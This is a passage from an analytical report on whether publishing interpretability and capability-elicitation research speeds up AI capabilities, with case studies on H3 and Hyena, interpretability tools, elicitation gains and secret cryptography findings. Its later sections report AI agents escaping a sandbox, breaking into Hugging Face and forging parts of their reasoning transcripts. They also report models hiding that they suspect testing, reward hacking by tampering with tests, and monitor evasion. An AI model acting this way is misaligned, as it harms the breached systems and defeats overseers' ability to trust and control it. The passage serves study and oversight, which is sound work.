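That contribution looks even smaller in the hybrids. H3 alone beats Gated State Spaces alone by 3 points, but by only 0.2 when each has two attention layers. A developer could have got most of H3's improvement by keeping two attention layers in an older design.

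### Hyena

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with H3, generalised the H3 design a few months later. A Hyena layer alternates between taking a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens and multiplying the result by a version of the input. H3 is the case with two rounds, and Gated State Spaces is the case with one. A small neural network generates the weights, so the layer can look back over any length of text without more parameters.

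The team added counting and arithmetic to the earlier tasks and made the set harder with more symbols and much longer sequences. On associative recall over about 131,000 tokens, Hyena answered 97.2% correctly and H3 only 0.6%, while the attention models ran out of memory. The team also reported that models ranked in the same order on these tasks as on the Pile. This is a practical use of interpretability, because if a test on a tiny model predicts how a design will do at larger scale, a developer can discard bad designs without training them at that scale.

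On real text the gains were smaller. With 355 million parameters, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, compared with 9.1 for a GPT model, and took 18% less computation to train, which the paper rounds to 20%. At about 125 million parameters there was almost no saving. Hyena ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000, but it was slower below roughly 4,000. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as the largest of these language models, so the results were weak evidence about whether the design would work at the scale companies cared about.

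### The dispute over credit

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented the two papers as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It pointed out that both teams credited Anthropic's work, and that Poli and colleagues wrote that theirs "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers. It said neither design was likely to become standard or to bring powerful AI much closer. Even so, it took the case as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. It also said that keeping such research private would have very large downsides, and it reached no conclusion about whether to publish.

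Lawrence Chan, who had written with Marius Hobbhahn about publishing interpretability research, replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much. People had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to leading models or survived being scaled up. He cited the Bitter Lesson, that general methods with more computing tend to beat designs with clever built-in structure. When someone asked which structures had lasted besides attention, the answer given in the thread was residual connections (which let information skip layers), better ways of encoding a token's position, and layer normalisation. Chan also admitted that so few advances last that each case provides little evidence, and that a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

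Another participant thought this comparison was too favorable to interpretability, because interpretability had led to just as few lasting improvements in alignment. By this person's count, many more papers had used it to improve capabilities, and nearly all of them relied on Anthropic's work on transformers. The participant thought this happened because Anthropic had studied how transformers work in general. When a field pursues whatever insights are easiest to find, most will be about capabilities, since those problems are easier and more people work on them. Research aimed narrowly at a model's values would avoid much of this.

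Someone else replied that if a problem is easy because it has many solutions, one more adds little. A single new approach may be a huge help on a problem that has hardly any workable ones. On that view, an insight useful for both alignment and capabilities could be worth more to alignment, even though capabilities researchers write more papers with it.

Some of the credit also belongs to older work. Fu and colleagues trace the associative recall task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others, written before transformers existed. Anthropic had already described induction heads in small models in 2021. If Anthropic had kept its 2022 paper private, the Stanford researchers would still have had a good test task, a published description of the mechanism and their own experience with state space models. Secrecy might have delayed H3 but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

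### Whether the gains lasted

Chan partly changed his mind in March 2024, after reading about Mamba, a later state space design in which the current token controls how much of the running summary to keep and how much to overwrite. Mamba matched well-tuned transformers trained with the same amount of computing, and its developers tested it on a small induction task. Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has real capabilities spillover. He thought it substantially weakened his earlier claim that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve leading models. He still gave interpretability little of the credit, because studying how models do toy tasks was an old idea and the Mamba team hadn't used the exact measurements from the induction heads paper.

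Mamba's summary has a fixed size, so it can't copy an arbitrarily long passage, a weakness that the induction task makes easy to see. Hybrids avoid this limit by keeping some attention. StripedHyena's developers found that a mixture of three quarters Hyena and one quarter transformer was twice as efficient to train as a pure transformer, which was twice as efficient as pure Hyena. The second comparison suggests that Hyena's 18% saving depended on which transformer it was compared with.

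By 2025 companies were releasing such hybrids as products. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 both combine layers of Mamba's successor with a few attention layers, and Nvidia reported that its model generated text up to six times as fast as comparable open transformers. So the strict form of Chan's reply, that nothing of this kind works at scale, no longer holds. The weaker form may still be right, since these are small or medium-sized open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the designs of their best models, so outsiders probably wouldn't know if an idea from interpretability had made those models more efficient.

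Interpretability also contributed less to hybrids than to the original H3, judging by the 0.2-point difference between H3 and Gated State Spaces when both had attention layers. No public experiment seems to have compared a modern hybrid with one whose designers had never heard of induction heads, and it's hard to see how anyone could run that comparison.

Other cases involve looser kinds of interpretability. Researchers noticed that many attention heads direct spare attention to the first few tokens of a text, which they called attention sinks. They also found that keeping those tokens in memory lets a model process very long texts efficiently. In 2025 researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team reported that adding a gate to each attention head improved results and removed the sinks. They found this by training about 30 variants, and studied the models' internals to explain why the gate worked.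 This is closer to the usual way of improving models than to the route that led to H3.

The Stanford essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to doubts that interpretability is helpful by urging researchers to seek methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. If the field took this advice, it would produce more practical results and also more spillover.

Interpretability might also shape training by detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour, and that probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, can detect it in real time. A developer could use such probes during training to withhold the reward from cheating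 attempts. This would make the model more honest, and probably more capable, because training would stop rewarding shortcuts. A measured capability gain from this method would be better evidence of spillover than H3, since the same tool would directly improve both honesty and capability.

### What other researchers did with the published work

The loss from withholding interpretability research depends on how much others build on it, and they have built on it a good deal. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zürich studied why induction heads appear when they do. For a simplified transformer and task, they proved that training can move the model's parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the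 square of the length of the text. Olsson and colleagues had worried about abilities that appear abruptly, and this formula is a first step toward predicting them.

Interpretability tools have gained more from publication. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It measures how small changes in the model's internal activity affect the output, averaged over many positions in many texts. A post on LessWrong then proposed the R-lens, which made the method more accurate on early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an Anthropic fellowship project built this improvement into another version, the J++ lens, which groups similar internal states, measures each group separately and mostly discards groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps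 of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

If Anthropic had kept the J-lens private, nobody outside the company could have proposed the R-lens. People who argued in 2023 that tools improve through use had this kind of loss in mind. The project released its code, the lenses and an online demonstration on an open Qwen model, so others can continue the work.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a more ambitious tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes a pattern of internal activity in ordinary English, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain the relevant information. Training doesn't explicitly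 reward descriptions for being truthful or easy to read, so the team checked the important findings with other methods.

Anthropic used these autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which matters because a model may behave better in tests than in use. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with access to the autoencoders were better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

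A private version would have served Anthropic's audit just as well, but everyone else would have gone without the training code and the trained autoencoders for popular open models that Anthropic released. Another developer could have rediscovered the idea, but perhaps not soon. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on this kind of interpretability. Few of them can be working on any one tool.

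Interpretability researchers are also spread across many organisations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from more than a dozen, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and small non-profit groups. If the big companies had shared research only with each other, they would have excluded many of these contributors. Individuals contribute as well. *Tracing Feature Circuits*, by the LessWrong author nuppal (2026), describes replacing the components of GPT-2 with networks that break their activity into more understandable parts. This requires only published methods and a model that anyone can download.

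Published methods are less useful when the model is closed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR judged that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

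The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. The words "interpretability" and "activation" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. Publishing every interpretability method would not have helped METR without access to the model. Henry adds that the tools might not have been good enough anyway, and points to a December 2025 judgement by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, who found that most current methods cope badly with the model behaviours that now matter most.

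### From explanation to monitoring

The DeepMind team made that judgement in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems it could solve directly and check by experiment. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but it now gives priority to work that can help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

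The old goal had proved difficult, partly because networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this overlap produces connections between unrelated concepts. Anthropic's researchers had found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku link concepts that never occurred together across millions of tokens. Such connections look meaningful to anyone reading the network like a computer program. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues were still studying the problem in a single-layer transformer.

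Other tools have advanced faster. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is also growing, because companies watch for misbehaviour mostly by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

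Between 2022 and 2026, interpretability went from explaining tiny models to auditing and monitoring commercial ones. The best-documented capability gain still came from the early exploratory work, when the safety uses were mostly hopes. This weakens the 2023 proportionality argument, which holds that interpretability's usefulness for alignment and its usefulness for capabilities rise together. Targeted tools may have less spillover into capabilities, as the participant in the H3 dispute predicted. But companies would be less likely to publish a capability gain than a safety audit, so the public record probably makes the gap between safety uses and capability gains look larger than it is.

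Interpretability might still face more publication restrictions as it becomes more useful, for reasons other than spillover. One reason is commercial competition. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, about an acquisition or partnership. Goodfire publishes its research today, but an owner competing with Anthropic and Google might let it publish less. Publishing the details of a working monitor also helps people who want to get past it. Developers could also train models to pass a published monitor, which is why Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to keep some tests of deceptive behaviour in reserve.

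So far there's little sign of companies keeping methods secret. Anthropic released the code for its autoencoders in May 2026, while it was changing direction, and Goodfire published its probes in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face made them more valuable. A company could publish a monitoring method but keep the exact settings of its own monitors secret. Other developers would lose little, because each would have to fit the monitor to its own model anyway.

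Findings about a particular closed model, like the facts about InstructGPT's contractors, would be harder to replace. Lindsey lists forensic investigation, or working out what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful, among the team's priorities. Only the company that holds the model can do that. Such findings are among the most embarrassing a company could publish, and they reveal little that a rival could use to build a better model.

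## The record of capability elicitation

After a company releases a model, users will try giving it worked examples, a web browser or a hundred attempts at the same task. Evaluators, the people who test models for dangerous abilities, therefore try these things before release. If they don't try hard enough, the company will underestimate the model's abilities.

Many safety promises assume that evaluators elicit a model's capabilities accurately. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and a network of government institutes agreed to share information about capability evaluations. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises to add protections once a model reaches a given level of capability. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, has warned that if-then commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to support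 them.

Suppose a company promises to add protections when a model completes half the tasks in a hacking test. The model completes 30% with a plain prompt and 55% with good tools. An evaluator who uses only the plain prompt reports that the model is well below the threshold, so the company never adds the protections, even though any user with the tools can get the model past 50%.

### Techniques and findings

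An evaluation like this produces a technique for getting more out of the model, such as a prompt, a set of tools or some extra training. It also produces a finding from using that technique, here that the model can complete 55% of the tasks. A company can publish either one and withhold the other.

Anyone who learns a technique can immediately use it on ordinary work. A finding mostly changes what people believe. It can still speed up development by showing rivals that something is possible, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably did, but they still have to work out how to do it.

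The losses from secrecy also differ, because outsiders can rediscover a technique more easily than a finding about a closed model. For example, they could work out InstructGPT's training method more easily than the facts about its contractors. If a closed model's maker stays silent about a finding, the governments, customers and other developers who would have acted on it may never learn of it.

### What a technique is worth

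Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much techniques applied after initial training improve a model. They reviewed access to tools, better prompts, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work over many steps), ways of choosing the best of several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Evaluators use most of the same techniques.

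A ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a knowledge test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced it, which they call the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique.

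Toolformer's developers took a model trained with about 1.5 × 10²² operations and taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or about 21 times as many. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, Davidson and colleagues report its gain as equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. Teaching the model to use the tools took only about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1% of the original training. Toolformer hardly improved on translation, so its gain there was 1.

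| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 or more on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent program | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
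| InstructGPT's training | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

The last row is RLHF, so the two agendas overlap. The training that a company uses to make a product helpful can also reveal to an evaluator what the underlying model could already do.

Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 from a calculator means that a model does arithmetic as well as one trained with 20 times the computation. It doesn't make the model as good overall, since more training improves nearly everything. The team found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they checked newer models.

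The LATS row shows how a weak test can mislead. GPT-3.5 running inside LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, even though GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computation to train. An evaluator who tested GPT-3.5 with only a basic prompt would have underestimated it.

These techniques are cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, and some of the fine-tuning they reviewed cost less than 0.01% as much as the original training. At that rate, a technique for a model like GPT-4 would cost less than $5,000 in computing, excluding labour. Few organisations can train a leading model, but thousands can afford to look for techniques that make one more capable, so keeping such a technique secret probably delays its spread only a little.

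An evaluator can't test for everything users will eventually try. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which a company starts its protections before a model reaches the dangerous level of ability. If a model that completes 50% of the hacking tasks is dangerous, and new techniques might add 15 percentage points while the model is in use, the protections should start at 35%. To choose the size of the buffer, a company needs to know how much such techniques have added in the past. This is a reason to publish measured gains even when the techniques stay private.

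More recent estimates still give these techniques a large role. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that enhancements after initial training can significantly improve models at low cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that leading models use four to five times as much training computation each year and that better algorithms make that computation go about three times as far, for a combined gain of more than a factor of ten. Adding the techniques that developers apply after training raises the total to more than 30, which implies that they contribute roughly another factor of three.

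Most of that factor of three presumably comes from companies improving their products. Safety evaluators are a small group by comparison, and much of what they try is already in commercial use. The spillover from their work depends on how often they find something that product teams haven't.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

In 2023 ARC Evals, an evaluation group that later became METR, had to decide how much to publish about its tests of language model agents, which carry out long tasks by planning, using tools and checking their own work. Paul Christiano, who had encouraged the project, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* for publishing the tasks, the results and a frank account of what the agents did well and badly. He also favored publishing small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results.

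Most of Christiano's case for publication rests on findings about what models can do. He argued that developers who underestimate their own systems won't guard them properly, and may assume, for example, that a model can't tell a test from real use. He also argued that governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, and thought this evidence would affect policy more than investment. In his view, people racing to build AI already have a good sense of what models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. He made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

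He was also fairly relaxed about techniques. Agents built from steps that people can read seemed safer to him than a larger model whose reasoning nobody can follow, and better agents would let people reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model. He worried about an "overhang", in which companies spend billions on larger models and very little on agents. Once they noticed, a small investment in agents could produce a sudden jump in ability.

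Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would give back about half a day later, because it uses up easy improvements that people would otherwise have made when more money was available. He also guessed that an extra day when AI is very powerful is worth at least two days now, since more people will then be working on the risks, with more realistic systems to study. If a later day is worth exactly two of today's, the half day gained makes up for the day lost. If it is worth four, the half day is worth two of today's days. If only a fifth of a day comes back, each later day must be worth five of today's to break even. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the returned time anywhere from 0 to 0.9 of a day, so the result could be a net gain or a net loss.

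Oliver Habryka agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good, but he rejected the argument about agents. He expected companies to build agents by training a model end to end on complicated tasks, which would produce something hard to inspect or align. Both men were partly right. Reinforcement learning produced o1 and R1, but much of those models' ability came from reasoning they wrote out in words.

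The debate over scaffolding came closest to the question of spillover. One participant pointed to Voyager, a program that lets a language model play Minecraft. Voyager did much better than AutoGPT, a popular agent program, and got worse when its developers removed parts of it. The participant argued that, for many tasks, someone will build a clumsy program that works passably well before any company trains a model to do the task properly. If so, publishing good scaffolding makes abilities available sooner. Habryka suspected that this was partly because outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's models and have to build around them, while OpenAI could simply train the ability in. On his account, published scaffolding helps outsiders more than it helps the leading companies.

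Another participant thought everything depended on what people would build anyway. In 2023 someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. If users are about to do the same thing regardless, an evaluator who tries it first, carefully and in a controlled setting, adds almost no risk. Building a better version than users would have tried, or building it much sooner, is probably a bad idea. But evaluators can't know beforehand what users will try. An evaluator who copies only what users already do will miss what they do next, which is the mistake elicitation should prevent.

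Nate Soares doubted the benefit because he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for responding to the news that dangerous capabilities had arrived. He would have preferred immediate hard limits on capabilities. This is a serious objection to Christiano's estimate, because a finding only helps if someone acts on it. Companies have since tied some of their protections to evaluation results, so a finding can now prompt at least some action.

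At the time, ARC Evals compromised by publishing a description of its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude without the transcripts, the details of the agents or most of the discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought it should eventually share much more.

Withholding the technique behind a finding makes the finding less useful, especially if it is negative. Davidson and colleagues review a 2023 test of four agents on the skills a model would need to copy itself and survive on its own. The agents managed the easiest tasks, such as searching files for a password, and failed harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. A reader who doesn't know how the agents worked can't tell whether the models lacked the ability or the evaluators hadn't found the right way to bring it out.

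Christiano's post also contains some evidence about rediscovery. Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people independently found that it did better when it reasoned step by step, and OpenAI staff had discussed the idea before training the model. The technique didn't spread at first because it didn't yet work very well and few people had access to GPT-3. The paper that Davidson and colleagues cite for it dates from 2022. Secrecy would have done little to stop people from finding the technique, but most evaluators needed someone to measure it carefully and publish the result before they could rely on it.

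### The weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 the public learned of a finding that companies had kept secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the first private talks to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and a government AI testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. According to the Reuters story in Geo News, Anthropic has held back since October and Google nearly stopped in November.

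On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but didn't identify the affected systems. The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

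Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. They don't affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

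They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said they ran such tests to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time to act.

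The companies therefore disclosed that their models could find such weaknesses, but not what the weaknesses are. They also withheld the "methods", which could mean the mathematics, how staff used the models, or both.

Some of the benefit still reached others. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice the day it appeared. A bank can follow that advice without understanding the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

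Secrecy also had drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the discoveries merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break whole systems. Engineers with many systems to replace would want to know which is true, and for which algorithms.

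Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted that the US agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards had issued a single statement that named no algorithms and gave no technical details. Academic cryptographers had mostly kept quiet. He understood that those who knew had promised secrecy and would risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke.

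### Disclosure or delay

凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that two experts disagreed about the value of secrecy. Cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that security improves through disclosure and that vagueness doesn't help. He expected other researchers to reproduce the results soon with unrestricted AI tools, and thought some might already have done so. Nick Sullivan, who worked on cryptographic systems at Apple and Cloudflare, also saw signs that others could reproduce the results, but he thought silence was still useful for a while because it gives defenders time and limits the damage.

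Since both expect rediscovery, they disagree about how the defenders should use the time before it happens. Sullivan's case is strongest if an attacker could quickly turn the published mathematics into a working attack while most of the internet still uses the old systems. When ordinary software has a bug, its owner can usually issue a fix before the details come out. Nobody can repair a flaw in the mathematics, so millions of organisations have to switch to something else.

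Schneier's case is stronger if the results are still some way from a practical attack, because publishing a result that nobody can yet exploit does less harm. On 30 November, before the government's announcement, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a publishable result, even one that stuns the field, is very different from a result that breaks real traffic. Cryptographers expect such breakthroughs and design for them. The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat supports his case, while VandeHei's account, in which the companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, supports Sullivan's.

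The dates give a rough idea of how long secrecy could delay other developers. If Anthropic made its discovery no later than October, and the estimate of a 90-day gap between Chinese and American models is right, a Chinese developer could match it by January 2027, before OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish changing even their own systems. If Anthropic made the discovery in the summer, the 90 days have already passed. But the estimate concerns the general ability of models, and a particular piece of mathematics could take much longer to find, or somebody could find it sooner by chance. Two companies have found weaknesses separately, which is evidence that a third could.

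The companies seem to share some of Schneier's doubts. In their statement they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they were arguing for the freedom to do the research, not to publish the results immediately.

### How much the case says about exposure

None of this was alignment research, because the tests measured what the models could do, not whether they would do what their developers intended. The hazard was misuse, since knowing about a flaw in encryption helps a thief or a spy but doesn't make anyone's next model more capable. Two direct competitors could therefore issue a joint statement, and it made sense to tell a foreign government while keeping the details from the public.

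The case shows that a finding can be highly exposed with almost no spillover. This finding was exposed because it could harm systems already in use. A rule that withheld research according to its effect on AI capabilities, like the one based on benchmark correlations, would have allowed its publication.

Anthropic's papers from the same week allow a rough comparison. On 30 November it published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. According to Johnson, the research suggests that the foundations of two post-quantum algorithms may be weaker than expected, but not by enough to stop people from using them. So Anthropic published a result about algorithms that organisations still plan to adopt and withheld one about algorithms they already depend on. The government had asked for a pause on code-breaking work, so this difference may reflect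 official pressure as much as the company's judgement.

Officials may not treat other evaluation results the same way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees what in code-breaking research, but he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has such a strong interest in it. A finding that a model deceives its users or hides abilities during tests threatens no such interest. A company might still withhold the finding to protect its reputation, but a code-breaking agency has much less reason to ask for secrecy.

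An evaluator who learns how to make a model do excellent mathematics by testing it on cryptography has a technique that may also work on other hard problems, including some in safety research. If the company withholds everything connected with the finding, it withholds the technique too. The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding could also make it harder for outside evaluators to measure what the models can do in this area, unless the companies give them versions without the safeguards.

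The public record almost certainly misses other cases. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them without explaining why it keeps this quiet. The encryption talks stayed secret for months, so a count of withheld evaluation findings made from public sources in October would have missed this one.

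## What companies and governments restrict in practice

AI companies seldom announce decisions not to publish. The joint statement on cryptography by OpenAI and Anthropic was a rare exception. Most of what outsiders know about company practice comes from current and former staff who spoke to reporters, answered other researchers' questions or wrote online about their jobs. Each of them saw only part of a company, and the people who talk may be unhappier or more loyal than their colleagues. Their accounts are evidence about which research companies restrict, but they contain very little evidence about how much that research loses from secrecy, because outsiders can't judge the value of papers they haven't read.

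### Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish studies of AI. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people familiar with the matter said that researchers also often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing its 2017 paper on transformers today.

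Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Google's Gemini look worse than other models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to get ahead of its rivals would have been glad to publish this research. Managers may have feared retaliation, or thought the papers would help people attack ChatGPT.

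The word "strategic" is broad enough that managers could presumably apply it to a safety method that improves Gemini. DeepMind has still published a good deal of safety work, including a roughly 100-page paper on its approach to AGI safety and an admission by its interpretability team that most existing techniques struggle.

The shorter a result's useful life, the more of its value is lost in a six-month embargo. A training method that stays useful for six years loses a twelfth of its value to outsiders. A finding about a particular model goes out of date much faster. If a company sells a model for nine months, and a researcher discovers at launch that it is easy to manipulate in a certain way, a six-month embargo leaves customers only three months to use the warning, so they lose two thirds of its value. DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, so a rival may sometimes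 publish an equivalent method before a six-month embargo ends.

In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that makes AI for scientists, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold as readily. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and millions of researchers have used it. She thought smaller groups in Europe could distinguish themselves by staying open. They could do that for interpretability, which a small team can study on a downloaded model, but few could do it for methods that require training a leading model.

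On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some British DeepMind employees had contracts forbidding them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), employees began checking their contracts after research engineer Sofia Liguori left in October over Google's military AI projects and told the BBC she had decided to ignore the clause. Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees, that staff can raise safety concerns internally, and that its new contracts no longer extend the ban beyond employment. Employees want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too.

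*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an employee who thought the clause was there to intimidate people even if Google couldn't enforce it. British law protects people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but an engineer would have to guess whether a particular warning about a model qualifies. Ordinary confidentiality terms already cover training methods, so a clause like this does nothing more to keep them from rivals. It discourages people from revealing embarrassing facts about a company's models or conduct, and outsiders are unlikely to discover those facts themselves. It also makes silence from former DeepMind staff weak evidence that the company has little to hide.

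### OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but most of their work went unpublished, and that the company should publish more of it. Most of the work he had seen concerned practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model will read). Fewer people worked on the risk that a model might seek power.

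A researcher then working at OpenAI accepted part of this. The researcher said the company published most of its work on risks to humanity's survival but did little of it, and that the unpublished work mostly dealt with practical risks. OpenAI rewarded people more for putting safety measures into products than for writing papers. The researcher had never met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to catastrophic risk. Someone else who had worked there replied that they had met such resistance on several projects. The first researcher then agreed that the company had probably blocked some people, and admitted to being unusually willing to ignore incentives.

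Two former OpenAI employees' accounts differ in a similar way. One, who had worked on policy, said that publishing had become harder over the years and required more approvals, and that the company particularly disliked papers that described a problem without offering a solution. The other said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

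These accounts are compatible if resistance depends on the topic and the manager. A dislike of problems without solutions would strongly affect elicitation research, because an evaluator who finds that a model can do something dangerous usually has no fix. That dislike doesn't always prevent publication, though. OpenAI published a warning that models may learn to hide their intentions if developers train their written reasoning to look acceptable, and researchers from many organisations soon issued a joint warning about the same risk.

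### Anthropic

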